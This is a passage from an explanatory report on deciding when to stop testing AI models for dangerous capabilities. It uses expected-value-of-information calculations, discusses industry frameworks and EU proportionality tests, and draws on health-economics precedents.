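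But the testers think the scaffold may be too weak, and even after the 400 failures they put h at 0.05. A round with a better scaffold would cost 5 and have a sensitivity of 0.3. As in the running example, it is worth 13.5, so they should run it. Another 400 attempts with the old scaffold would be worth almost nothing, because the testers already know that the model rarely or never succeeds with it.

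The precision rule can also keep testers working after they have settled the decision. If a model succeeds in 3 of its first 10 attempts, and one success is enough for the developer to restrict it, the EVSI of the next attempt is zero. But narrowing the interval to 5 points at a 30% success rate would take about 1,600 attempts. The extra precision would be useful only if the developer had defined the hazard as a success rate above some level near 30%.

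Evaluators can combine the two rules by using optstop to decide how many attempts to make within a round and EVSI to decide whether to run another. In the running example, computing accounts for only 0.1 of a round's cost, c = 5, so saving 81% of the attempts would barely change c. If optstop also halved the three-day delay without making the round less sensitive, c would fall to about 2.9, and the evaluator should stop after five failures instead of three.

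### When the score stops rising

Some evaluators increase the token budget until performance levels off. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it plans to define by checking whether the difficulty of the hardest tasks a model can solve has stopped rising with more compute. A failure above this budget is better evidence of a real limit than a failure below it, where the model may have run out of tokens.

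In a review of ways to measure capability, METR describes a similar practice of scoring a model at a "practical plateau", where further spending adds little. METR notes that this score is undefined if the curve never flattens. Reaching the plateau can also take a great deal of spending. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. On tasks that would take a human engineer weeks, one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

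Whether a curve looks flat depends on how testers measure its slope. METR notes that many studies report roughly equal gains each time the budget grows by the same proportion. If every doubling adds 3 percentage points, going from 50 million tokens to 51 million adds less than 0.1 of a point, which looks like a plateau, even though going to 100 million would add 3 points.

A flat stretch can also come before a jump, particularly if the test suite has no tasks of intermediate difficulty. For example, a suite might contain hacking tasks that would take a skilled person one, two or 20 hours. A model solves the two-hour tasks with 5 million tokens but would need at least 30 million for the 20-hour task. The longest task it can solve is therefore the same at 10 million and 20 million tokens, so testers who follow the plateau rule stop at 20 million.

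Under the EVSI rule, the testers would ask how likely the flat stretch would be if the model had the capability. If no model could have finished the 20-hour task with 20 million tokens, the failure is no evidence about the hazard, so h stays at 0.05 and a run with 40 million tokens and a sensitivity of 0.3 is still worth 13.5. If half of the models with the capability would have shown it by 20 million tokens, the flat stretch lowers h to about 0.026 and the value of the longer run to 6.9, which is still more than its cost of 5.

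Testers can make plateaus more reliable by adding tasks of intermediate length or giving credit for partial progress. They should also check that the rules of the test aren't causing the plateau. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models resubmit their answers improved performance on all five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. METR adds that an agent may choose a different strategy if it expects to work for a week instead of a day. A curve traced within one long run may therefore differ from one built from separate runs whose budgets the agent knows in advance.

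Testers do not always have a reason to continue when the curve is still rising. If the attacker in the hazard definition can afford only 10 million tokens per attempt, an improvement at 100 million has little bearing on what that attacker could do today. But if token prices fell tenfold while the release decision was still in force, the same attacker could afford 100 million, so the testers would need to know how the model performs with that many tokens.

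### When more testing would be disproportionate

The precision and plateau rules take no account of how much harm the information could prevent. European regulators have a legal reason to consider this. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks that those models may pose, and EU law requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, consider how to apply this principle to testing. Their article, in the journal *Science*, draws on workshops that the European Commission's AI Office organised, though the views in it are personal. They set out three tests:

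- **Suitability.** The evaluation must provide enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in the model's performance, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous.
- **Necessity.** No other evaluation may be at least as effective with a smaller burden. The burden includes staff time and computing, but also intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model.
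- **Balancing.** The burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. This depends on how dangerous the model seems, how confident the evaluators are in that estimate, and how large the provider is.

Much of this matches the EVSI calculation. The first two tests compare evaluations by how informative and how costly they are, and the third compares an evaluation's value with its cost. But the two approaches can give different results. A quick evaluation with a sensitivity of 0.01 might be too weak to count as suitable, yet at h = 0.05 it is worth 0.45, so testers should run it if it costs 0.1. At h = 0.20, an evaluation with a sensitivity of 0.3 could pass the first two tests and still be worth nothing if it is the only round the testers have time for.

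The balancing test is also more lenient than the EVSI rule, because it rules out only a clear imbalance. In the running example, the fourth round is worth 4.8 and costs 5, so an evaluator following the EVSI rule should stop before it, but a regulator applying the balancing test could reasonably require it. A regulator might also ask less of a small company for which 5 is a heavy burden. An EVSI calculation that counts everyone's losses equally would not make that adjustment.

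Mougan and colleagues recommend testing in tiers. Evaluators would start with methods that need few resources, such as multiple-choice questions, because a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed at the real one. If the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk, they would move on to more realistic tasks, longer runs and better tools until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Mougan and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle, which is also binding in EU law, gives evaluators a substantial reason to keep testing until then.

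Their case study concerns an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. It compares three existing evaluations:

| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted vulnerabilities after seeing the relevant code | Low |
| BountyBench | Complete a wider range of tasks in conditions closer to those of human experts | Higher, with several systems to set up |
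| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more varied set of vulnerabilities | Apparently the highest |

Because the model gets so much help on HonestCyberEval, a failure is informative but a success is only a weak sign of danger. Mougan and colleagues conclude that all three methods include evaluations that pass the necessity test, since each offers some level of effectiveness that the others can't match with less burden. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and the others only if there were signs of higher risk.

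An EVSI calculation can help decide whether to start with the cheap test. Suppose h is 0.20, and there is a screening test that costs 1 and in which the model gets a lot of help. Out of 100 models, 20 have the capability, and 19 of those pass the screening test, as do 32 of the 80 harmless models. The developer releases any model that fails. A more demanding test has no false positives and a sensitivity of 0.9, which is the same for hazardous models that have passed the screening test. The table gives the expected total loss, including the cost of testing.

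| Plan | Demanding test costs 5 | Demanding test costs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict without testing | 100 | 100 |
| Screening test only, restricting models that pass | 62 | 62 |
| Demanding test only | 43 | 63 |
| Screening test, then the demanding test for models that pass | 50 | 60 |

Testing in tiers is the best plan when the demanding test costs 25, but not when it costs 5. The screening test wrongly clears one hazardous model in every 100 models tested, which adds 10 to the expected loss. Skipping the demanding test for the 49 that fail screening makes up for this only if that test costs more than about 18.6. Evaluators should therefore check how often a cheap first test would wrongly clear a hazardous model before they rely on it to save money.

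Mougan and colleagues call weighing information against burden "an open challenge" that requires a normative judgment as well as science, and they don't propose a formula like the EVSI rule. They also argue that no single metric can capture how informative an evaluation is, because one evaluation may be better for one part of a risk and worse for another. The EVSI rule produces a single number because it counts information only for its effect on a particular decision. Setting L and K still requires a normative judgment about how bad each outcome would be.

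### When the evaluator has made the required effort

AI companies' published frameworks usually describe how hard testers should try. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires tests to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. OpenAI says this includes using the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. If the company plans to release the weights, testers should also consider fine-tuning.

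Testing under this framework begins with automated evaluations that have preset warning levels. If the model stays below those levels, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. The group can also request a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study. The framework treats the result of any single elicitation effort as a lower bound on what the model can do, because scaffolds and methods keep improving.

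The company's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats this point about lower bounds. It also says that OpenAI currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. These estimates are close to h and L, but the evaluation rules in the two frameworks don't compare them with the cost of another round.

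Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026. The company's Astra model had come close to the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reports that the company ran additional evaluations and concluded that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the EVSI rule, extra testing like this is worthwhile only if it could change the safeguards.

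In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, but doesn't set an amount. The original 2023 policy included a figure of 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, explaining that new research can make specific methods outdated.

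Anthropic (2026) also publishes a history of the policy, including a review of its first year. The company admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. It had also finished one set of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline because staff were improving their elicitation. Anthropic said the delay led to better evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay counted as a failure to comply with the fixed deadline, but the EVSI rule would have allowed it if the improvement was worth waiting three days.

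According to Mougan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and also requires evaluations to address specific risk scenarios, be highly rigorous, and match how people are expected to use the model. It also requires more extensive evaluations depending on the results of "lighter-touch" ones. This requirement is the closest to the EVSI rule, because the amount of testing depends on what earlier tests found.

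A fixed amount of effort can be about right for one model and far from right for another. The next table compares the best plan in the running example with a policy of running up to four rounds on every model and stopping early only after a success.

| h | Expected total with up to four rounds | Best plan | Expected total with best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.1 | Release without testing | 10.0 |
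| 0.05 | 35.4 | Up to three rounds | 35.2 |
| 0.20 | 81.8 | Up to eight rounds | 65.5 |
| 0.60 | 115.6 | Restrict without testing | 100.0 |

At h = 0.05 the fixed rule costs almost nothing extra. At 0.01 and 0.60 it wastes money on tests that are unlikely to change the decision, and at 0.20 it stops too early. A rule that sets the testing budget as a share of training compute could have the same problem, since testing isn't necessarily most useful for models that were expensive to train.

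Matching the adversary's effort is a better standard because it relates testing to the threat, but it leaves out the burden of safeguards. If restricting the model is a small enough burden, the developer should do so without spending months imitating a well-funded attacker.

### The case for simpler rules

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's evaluation rules require an EVSI calculation, and there is good reason to prefer a simpler rule. The calculation depends on disputable numbers that a developer may have an interest in getting wrong. In the running example, a developer who sets h at 0.018 instead of 0.05 can justify releasing the model without any testing, and an outsider would find it hard to prove the lower figure unreasonable.

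An auditor can easily check whether testers ran four rounds or spent 1% of compute. With optstop, the evaluator has to choose the interval width and a few other settings, and the tool records every decision to stop and the reason. Evaluators can also try it on completed results, or run it in the background of a full evaluation, before they allow it to stop anything. More complicated rules don't always perform better. In one of Fletcher and Stevenson's tests on medical reviews, reading a fixed number of documents beat all three of their decision-based policies.

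Following a simple rule still implies values for the disputed numbers, even if nobody writes them down. Suppose a company has finished its required rounds but still puts h at 0.04, and it declines another round that costs $5 million and has a sensitivity of 0.3. That choice makes sense only if L − K, the amount by which the cost of a mistaken release exceeds the cost of restricting the model, is less than $5 million/(0.04 × 0.3), or about $417 million. If the company believes the difference is $900 million, it should run the round. Without the calculation, the company and an auditor might both miss the inconsistency.

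Rules that are easy to audit can measure the wrong thing. An auditor can confirm from optstop's records that an estimate is precise, but not that the scaffold was good. Anthropic's 1% figure was easy to check, and the company dropped it after 13 months.

A regulator could use a simple rule as a minimum and require an EVSI calculation from any developer who wants to stop there. Developers would then gain less by understating h, because doing so could not reduce testing below the minimum. With a minimum of three rounds, a developer who puts h at 0.01 still has to run them, at an expected cost of about 15. If h really is 0.01, the rounds save only about 6 on average, so the minimum wastes about 9. If h is really 0.05, the three rounds reduce the expected total from 50 to 35.2.

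## Checking a stopping calculation

A regulator, an auditor or a company's board may have to judge someone else's decision to stop testing. Suppose the developer in the running example sends a reviewer a memo, reporting that three rounds have failed, that h has fallen from 5% to 1.77%, and that a fourth round would be worth 4.8 but cost 5. The developer therefore plans to stop testing and release the model. The reviewer should begin with a check that needs no arithmetic.

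### Could any result have changed the decision?

The memo should state what the developer would have done after a success, who had the authority to order it, and whether there was still time to do it. If the developer would have done the same thing after every result, or had already made a commitment it couldn't reverse, the check fails because the rounds had no value for the decision.

Often the developer would probably, but not certainly, restrict the model after a success. If a is the probability that it would, the value of a round when release is the default becomes a × hs(L − K). The first round in the example is worth 13.5 if the developer is certain to act, so it covers its cost of 5 only if a is above 37%.

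Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, state the same condition for evaluation programmes in general. If a company's repairs can't depend on what its evaluations find, the programme's net value is minus its cost. They examined a programme at micro1, a recruitment company whose AI agent interviews job candidates live by video. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, on nine aspects such as delays and conversation structure. Zhang and Esposito compared these scores with the log of changes to the agent's code and, from May, with support tickets.

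Findings arrived about every two weeks, but the company changed the agent's behaviour in production only three times, once in April and twice in July. After adjustment for differences between reviewers, the rate of critical failures, such as dropped sessions, rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August. Zhang and Esposito attribute the spring rise to a problem that had been found but not yet fixed. But the rate began to fall well before the July changes, and a company that groups its changes into a few large releases would produce the same pattern.

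The log doesn't show whether anyone acted on the findings, because no entry cites one. Code changes were no more common near the dates when reviewers signed off their scores than expected by chance (63% fell within a week of such a date, against an expected 67%). But in simulations where every change followed a finding, this test detected the link only 37% of the time. The company also evaluated the whole deployment, so there is no unevaluated part to compare it with. The case covers one company and one agent, and the programme measured reliability, not hazards, so it can't show how often developers ignore evaluations. It does show that reviewers should ask for a record, made at the time, of which finding prompted each decision.

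A claim that no result could change the decision also needs checking when the developer plans to restrict the model. Even if one round could not change the decision, a series of rounds might, as was the case at h = 0.20.

### Solving the rule for each input

The next check is how wrong each input would have to be to reverse the decision. When release is the default, another round breaks even when hs(L − K) = c. Solving for each input in turn gives:

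h = c/[s(L − K)]

s = c/[h(L − K)]

L = K + c/(hs)

K = L − c/(hs)

| Input | Value in the memo | Another round pays if the true value is | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1.77% | above 1.85% | +4% |
| s | 0.30 | above 0.313 | +4% |
| L | 1,000 | above 1,040 | +4% |
| K | 100 | below 60 | −40% |
| c | 5 | below 4.79 | −4% |

Narrow margins like these are normal, because an evaluator who follows the rule stops at the first failure that takes h below the break-even point. With s = 0.3, each failure removes about 30% of h, so h can't end up much more than 30% below that point. A small error does little damage, since running a fourth round would raise the expected total only from 35.2 to 35.4.

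The check fails if a value the reviewer finds plausible lies far beyond the break-even point. If L could easily be 3,000, the fourth round is worth 15.4, about three times its cost. The safeguard cost K matters much less here, because it is small compared with L. A reviewer with time to investigate only one should choose L.

Break-even analysis is also useful when nobody can estimate an input. Zhang and Esposito could not tell how much of the agent's improvement was due to the evaluations, so they calculated how much the programme would need to have caused to cover its cost of $7,806 a month in reviewers' pay. By September 2026, candidates were filing 428 fewer interview-related tickets a month than they would have if the ratio of these to technical tickets had stayed at its May level. If each ticket costs the company $100, the programme must have caused at least 18% of that reduction to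 break even. If each costs $25, the share rises to 73%.

An engineer may be able to judge whether 18% is believable without knowing the true share. However, the calculation leaves out the engineers' time, and choosing September makes the result look better, because the average reduction from June to September was much smaller.

### Changing several inputs together

When you solve for one input, you assume the others are right. The table below varies three inputs at once, holding K at 100 and c at 5, and recomputes the default for every combination. "Run" means the next round is worth its cost by itself. "Series" means only a plan of several rounds is worth its cost. Any other entry is the action the developer should take after stopping. Rounds are independent throughout.

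| L | s | h = 0.5% | h = 1% | h = 2% | h = 5% | h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.1 | Release | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| 300 | 0.3 | Release | Release | Release | Release | Run |
| 300 | 0.5 | Release | Release | Release | Release | Run |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | Release | Release | Release | Release | Run |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | Release | Release | Run | Run | Run |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | Release | Release | Run | Run | Run |
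| 3,000 | 0.1 | Release | Release | Run | Restrict | Restrict |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | Release | Run | Run | Series | Series |
| 3,000 | 0.5 | Run | Run | Run | Run | Series |

The hazard probability, h, matters most, and changing it alters the decision to stop or continue in seven of the nine rows. The decision is stable at h = 0.5%, where releasing is best in eight of the nine cases, and when L is at least 1,000, s is at least 0.3 and h is at least 2%, where more testing is always worthwhile. The cases at h = 2% are almost evenly split, with releasing best in four and another round best in five.

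Raising the sensitivity s from 0.1 to 0.3 changes the decision from stopping to testing in six of the 15 cases, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 does so in only one. A reviewer therefore has good reason to ask whether a method's sensitivity could be as low as 0.1, but little reason to argue about whether it is 0.3 or 0.5.

After deciding to stop, the developer may either release or restrict the model. With L = 3,000 and s = 0.1, it should stop and release at h = 1%, but stop and restrict at h = 5%. A memo that recommends stopping is incomplete unless it explains which action follows and why.

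A default that never changes is the sign of a badly made table. At L = 3,000, s = 0.3 and h = 5%, restriction has become the default, so the next round is worth nothing by itself. Someone who kept using the formula for release would value it at 43.5.

### Checking the record

Correct arithmetic doesn't help if the developer chose the inputs to get the answer it wanted. The memo's calculation would no longer support stopping if L were 1,050 instead of 1,000, and anyone who wanted to stop could find a reason to prefer the lower figure. The reviewer should therefore ask for a dated copy of the inputs from before the first round. It is a warning sign if an input changed in favour of stopping after the results came in and no new evidence explains the change.

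Health economists have a similar safeguard. The *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement*, a 28-item checklist, includes an item on whether researchers prepared an analysis plan and where readers can find it. A plan can still be too vague. *A feasibility study incorporating a pilot randomised controlled trial of oral feeding*, the protocol for a trial of feeding tubes, sets out how the researchers will value further research. It states that "relatively small" values would suggest no more is needed, but that what counts as small is a judgement. A developer's plan should state what cost the developer will compare with the value of a round.

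The reviewer can then check whether the evaluator updated h correctly after each failure. The odds before and after n failed rounds reveal the sensitivity that the evaluator must have used:

s = 1 − (odds after / odds before)^(1/n)

For the memo, this gives 0.3, as it should. If the memo had reported a fall from 5% to 0.5%, the implied sensitivity would be 0.54, and the reviewer should ask why it is higher. The evaluator may have counted some early runs twice, once in the starting value of h and again as failures. If h has not changed, the evaluator has skipped the update and will overvalue every further round.

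Evaluators can use a log of the methods used in each round to check whether the failures should be counted separately. Three rounds that used the same prompts and agent scaffold, or that failed for the same reason, suggest that they should not. If the method could not reach half of the hazard, h after three failures is about 3.4%, not 1.77%, and a round using a different method may still be worth its cost.

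The log should also name the graders. At micro1, one grader scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than another. When the stricter grader joined in May, the average score stopped rising, although the agent was still improving. In elicitation, a stricter grader could make a new method look like a failure. Zhang and Esposito recommend having two people score part of every batch. A reviewer should be suspicious of any comparison between rounds that had no grader in common.

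Finally, the results must apply to the system the developer is about to release. Zhang and Esposito found that the interviewing agent's performance also shifted between logged changes. They estimate that after about five weeks without evaluation, the company could no longer have told whether performance had changed by as much as the largest change seen around a release. The uncertainty range for that estimate is one to 21 weeks, so it can't be used to judge how long elicitation results stay valid. But if the memo doesn't identify the version tested, or the developer has since added tools, the reviewer should ask for new tests.

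### How health economists decide whether to fund another trial

Health economists have used EVSI for a closely related decision, whether another clinical trial is worth its cost. In *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, Homer, Shen and colleagues (2018) considered whether women in the UK should have an invasive bladder test before surgery for incontinence. In a pilot trial, doctors randomly assigned 222 women to have the test or not. Over six months, treating the women who had the test cost an average of £138 less, mainly because fewer of them went on to have surgery. Differences in health were close to zero. Neither result was statistically significant, so the pilot didn't settle which policy was better.

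Homer and colleagues valued each additional year in full health at £20,000 to put health and money in the same unit. They estimated that a larger trial would provide information worth £30 million. It would cost £1.8 million to run, and the delay in reaching a decision would cost another £8.9 million, so the net gain was about £19 million. Most of the cost came from delay, as it does in a round of elicitation. The best size for the trial was 404 women.

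This calculation does well on the break-even check, since the trial would still cover its cost if the information were worth only 36% of the estimate. Homer and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a different quality-of-life questionnaire. This reversed the default, as omitting the test now looked better, but the estimated value of the trial rose to £61 million and its best size barely changed, at 416 women. The weak point is the data, because fewer than half of the women completed either questionnaire at both the start and the end. Both analyses had this problem, so their agreement does not remove it.

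In a Swedish study, *Value of information*, Bartha, Davidson and colleagues (2013) examined whether to continue a trial of fluid treatment during hip-fracture surgery after the first 100 of a planned 460 patients. This decision is closer to the one in elicitation. They estimated that perfect information would be worth €204 per patient, or €6.19 million for the 30,400 patients whose treatment might depend on it. They call further research that costs less than this "potentially" cost-effective, but also suggest that such models justify saying that more funding is warranted. That second claim needs an EVSI, because a real trial does not provide perfect information. A memo fails the check if it also uses the value of perfect information in place of an EVSI.

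*Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design* avoids this mistake by using the EVPI only as a first screen. Researchers then calculate the EVSI of each specific design and subtract its cost. Official guidance sometimes requires less. *Revised methods guide for economic evaluation studies of health technologies in Portugal* describes the country's new rules for companies seeking public funding for a treatment, which require a single table of the additional evidence that could be valuable at the next appraisal. A regulator could ask an AI developer for a similar table of the elicitation methods the developer had not tried.

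The gains from stopping trials this way may be modest. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (Flight, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) reports what would have happened in three completed British trials if researchers had stopped recruiting when another pair of patients was no longer worth the cost.

| Trial | Change in average sample size | Change in expected net benefit |
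|---|---|---|
| Surgery or a sling for a broken shoulder | −42% | +0.27% |
| Computer-based speech therapy after a stroke | +75% | +6.7% |
| Hydroxychloroquine for arthritis of the hand | +40% | +0.19% |

The rule called for more patients in two of the three trials, so it is not simply a way to save money. Flight and colleagues point out that the original trials were not designed to maximise this measure of benefit, so it is unsurprising that they did worse on it. The comparisons are also retrospective, and the main test will be trials that use the method from the start.

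### Why few health agencies require it

*A Roadmap to the Use of Value of Information Analysis* (Grimm, Glynn and colleagues) compared how Australia, Canada, England and Wales, the Netherlands and Norway assess new treatments. Only the Netherlands required value-of-information analysis, starting in October 2024. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (2026) reports that researchers who use the analysis to design trials have typically used it to supplement the ordinary sample size calculation.

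Part of the reason is practical. *The INVEST project*, which examined how researchers use existing evidence when they design trials, suggests that these analyses take more time and expertise than other methods and need inputs that may not exist. Other obstacles arise before the calculation begins. In *Implementation Barriers to Value of Information Analysis in Health Technology Decision Making*, Grimm, Pouwels and colleagues (2021) followed a Dutch decision about which type of breast scan to use for cancer screening. They found gaps in skills, unfavourable attitudes and difficulty formulating the objective of the assessment. An AI developer has the same difficulty if it can't say what a result would change.

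Low uptake of formal calculations doesn't show that the reasoning behind them is wrong. One participant interviewed for *How can health economics be used in the design and analysis* said that formal calculations were rare but informal rules of thumb based on the same ideas were common.

### Do invented inputs give false precision?

The most serious objection is that the calculation makes guesses look like measurements. Nobody has observed h, s or L, so comparing 4.8 with 5 suggests a precision that the evaluator doesn't have. *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information*, a health economics paper, explains that the researchers had very little information about the long-term effects of the condition they were studying. They chose values that were "not evidence based" so that learning more about those effects would have some value. This was acceptable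 for demonstrating a computing method, but would be a serious fault in advice to a funder.

Defenders reply that stopping by any other rule also implies values for these inputs. The alternative to a calculation is usually expert opinion, which also has faults. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, say that expert consensus, the usual way of setting priorities for medical research, tends to lack transparency and may give special interests too much influence.

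The input table supports the objection for some ranges of inputs but not for others. If the reviewer accepts only that h is between 1% and 5%, and s and L could take any value in the table, 15 of the 27 combinations favour release, 11 favour more testing and one favours restriction. These ranges don't settle the decision, and reporting a single figure such as 4.8 would hide that. But if the reviewer is confident that h is no more than 0.5% and L no more than 1,000, every combination favours release, so the decision doesn't depend on the exact values.

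The reply also needs qualifying. A developer who stops and releases the model acts as if one of the table's 24 "Release" entries were correct. These include a 10% chance of a hazard with a weak test and a modest loss, and a 0.5% chance with a better test and a loss ten times as large. So the decision implies a judgement, but an outsider can't tell which one, and a developer who stopped because of a deadline may not have made it consciously. This is a good reason to require developers to write down their inputs, though it doesn't show that those inputs are accurate.

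When the evaluator can give only a range for h, the calculation should use the probability-weighted average rather than the value that feels most typical. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%, with s = 0.3 and L = 1,000. Using the geometric mean, 1.6%, the evaluator would value the next round at 4.3 and stop. The average is 2.75%, which makes the round worth 7.4, so the evaluator should run it.

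An unnecessary round wastes at most its cost of 5, but stopping when h is really 5% raises the expected total from 35.2 to 50, a loss of nearly 15. When the inputs are too uncertain to settle whether to stop, the reviewer should therefore lean towards one more round, provided that c already includes any delay and any harm the test might do.
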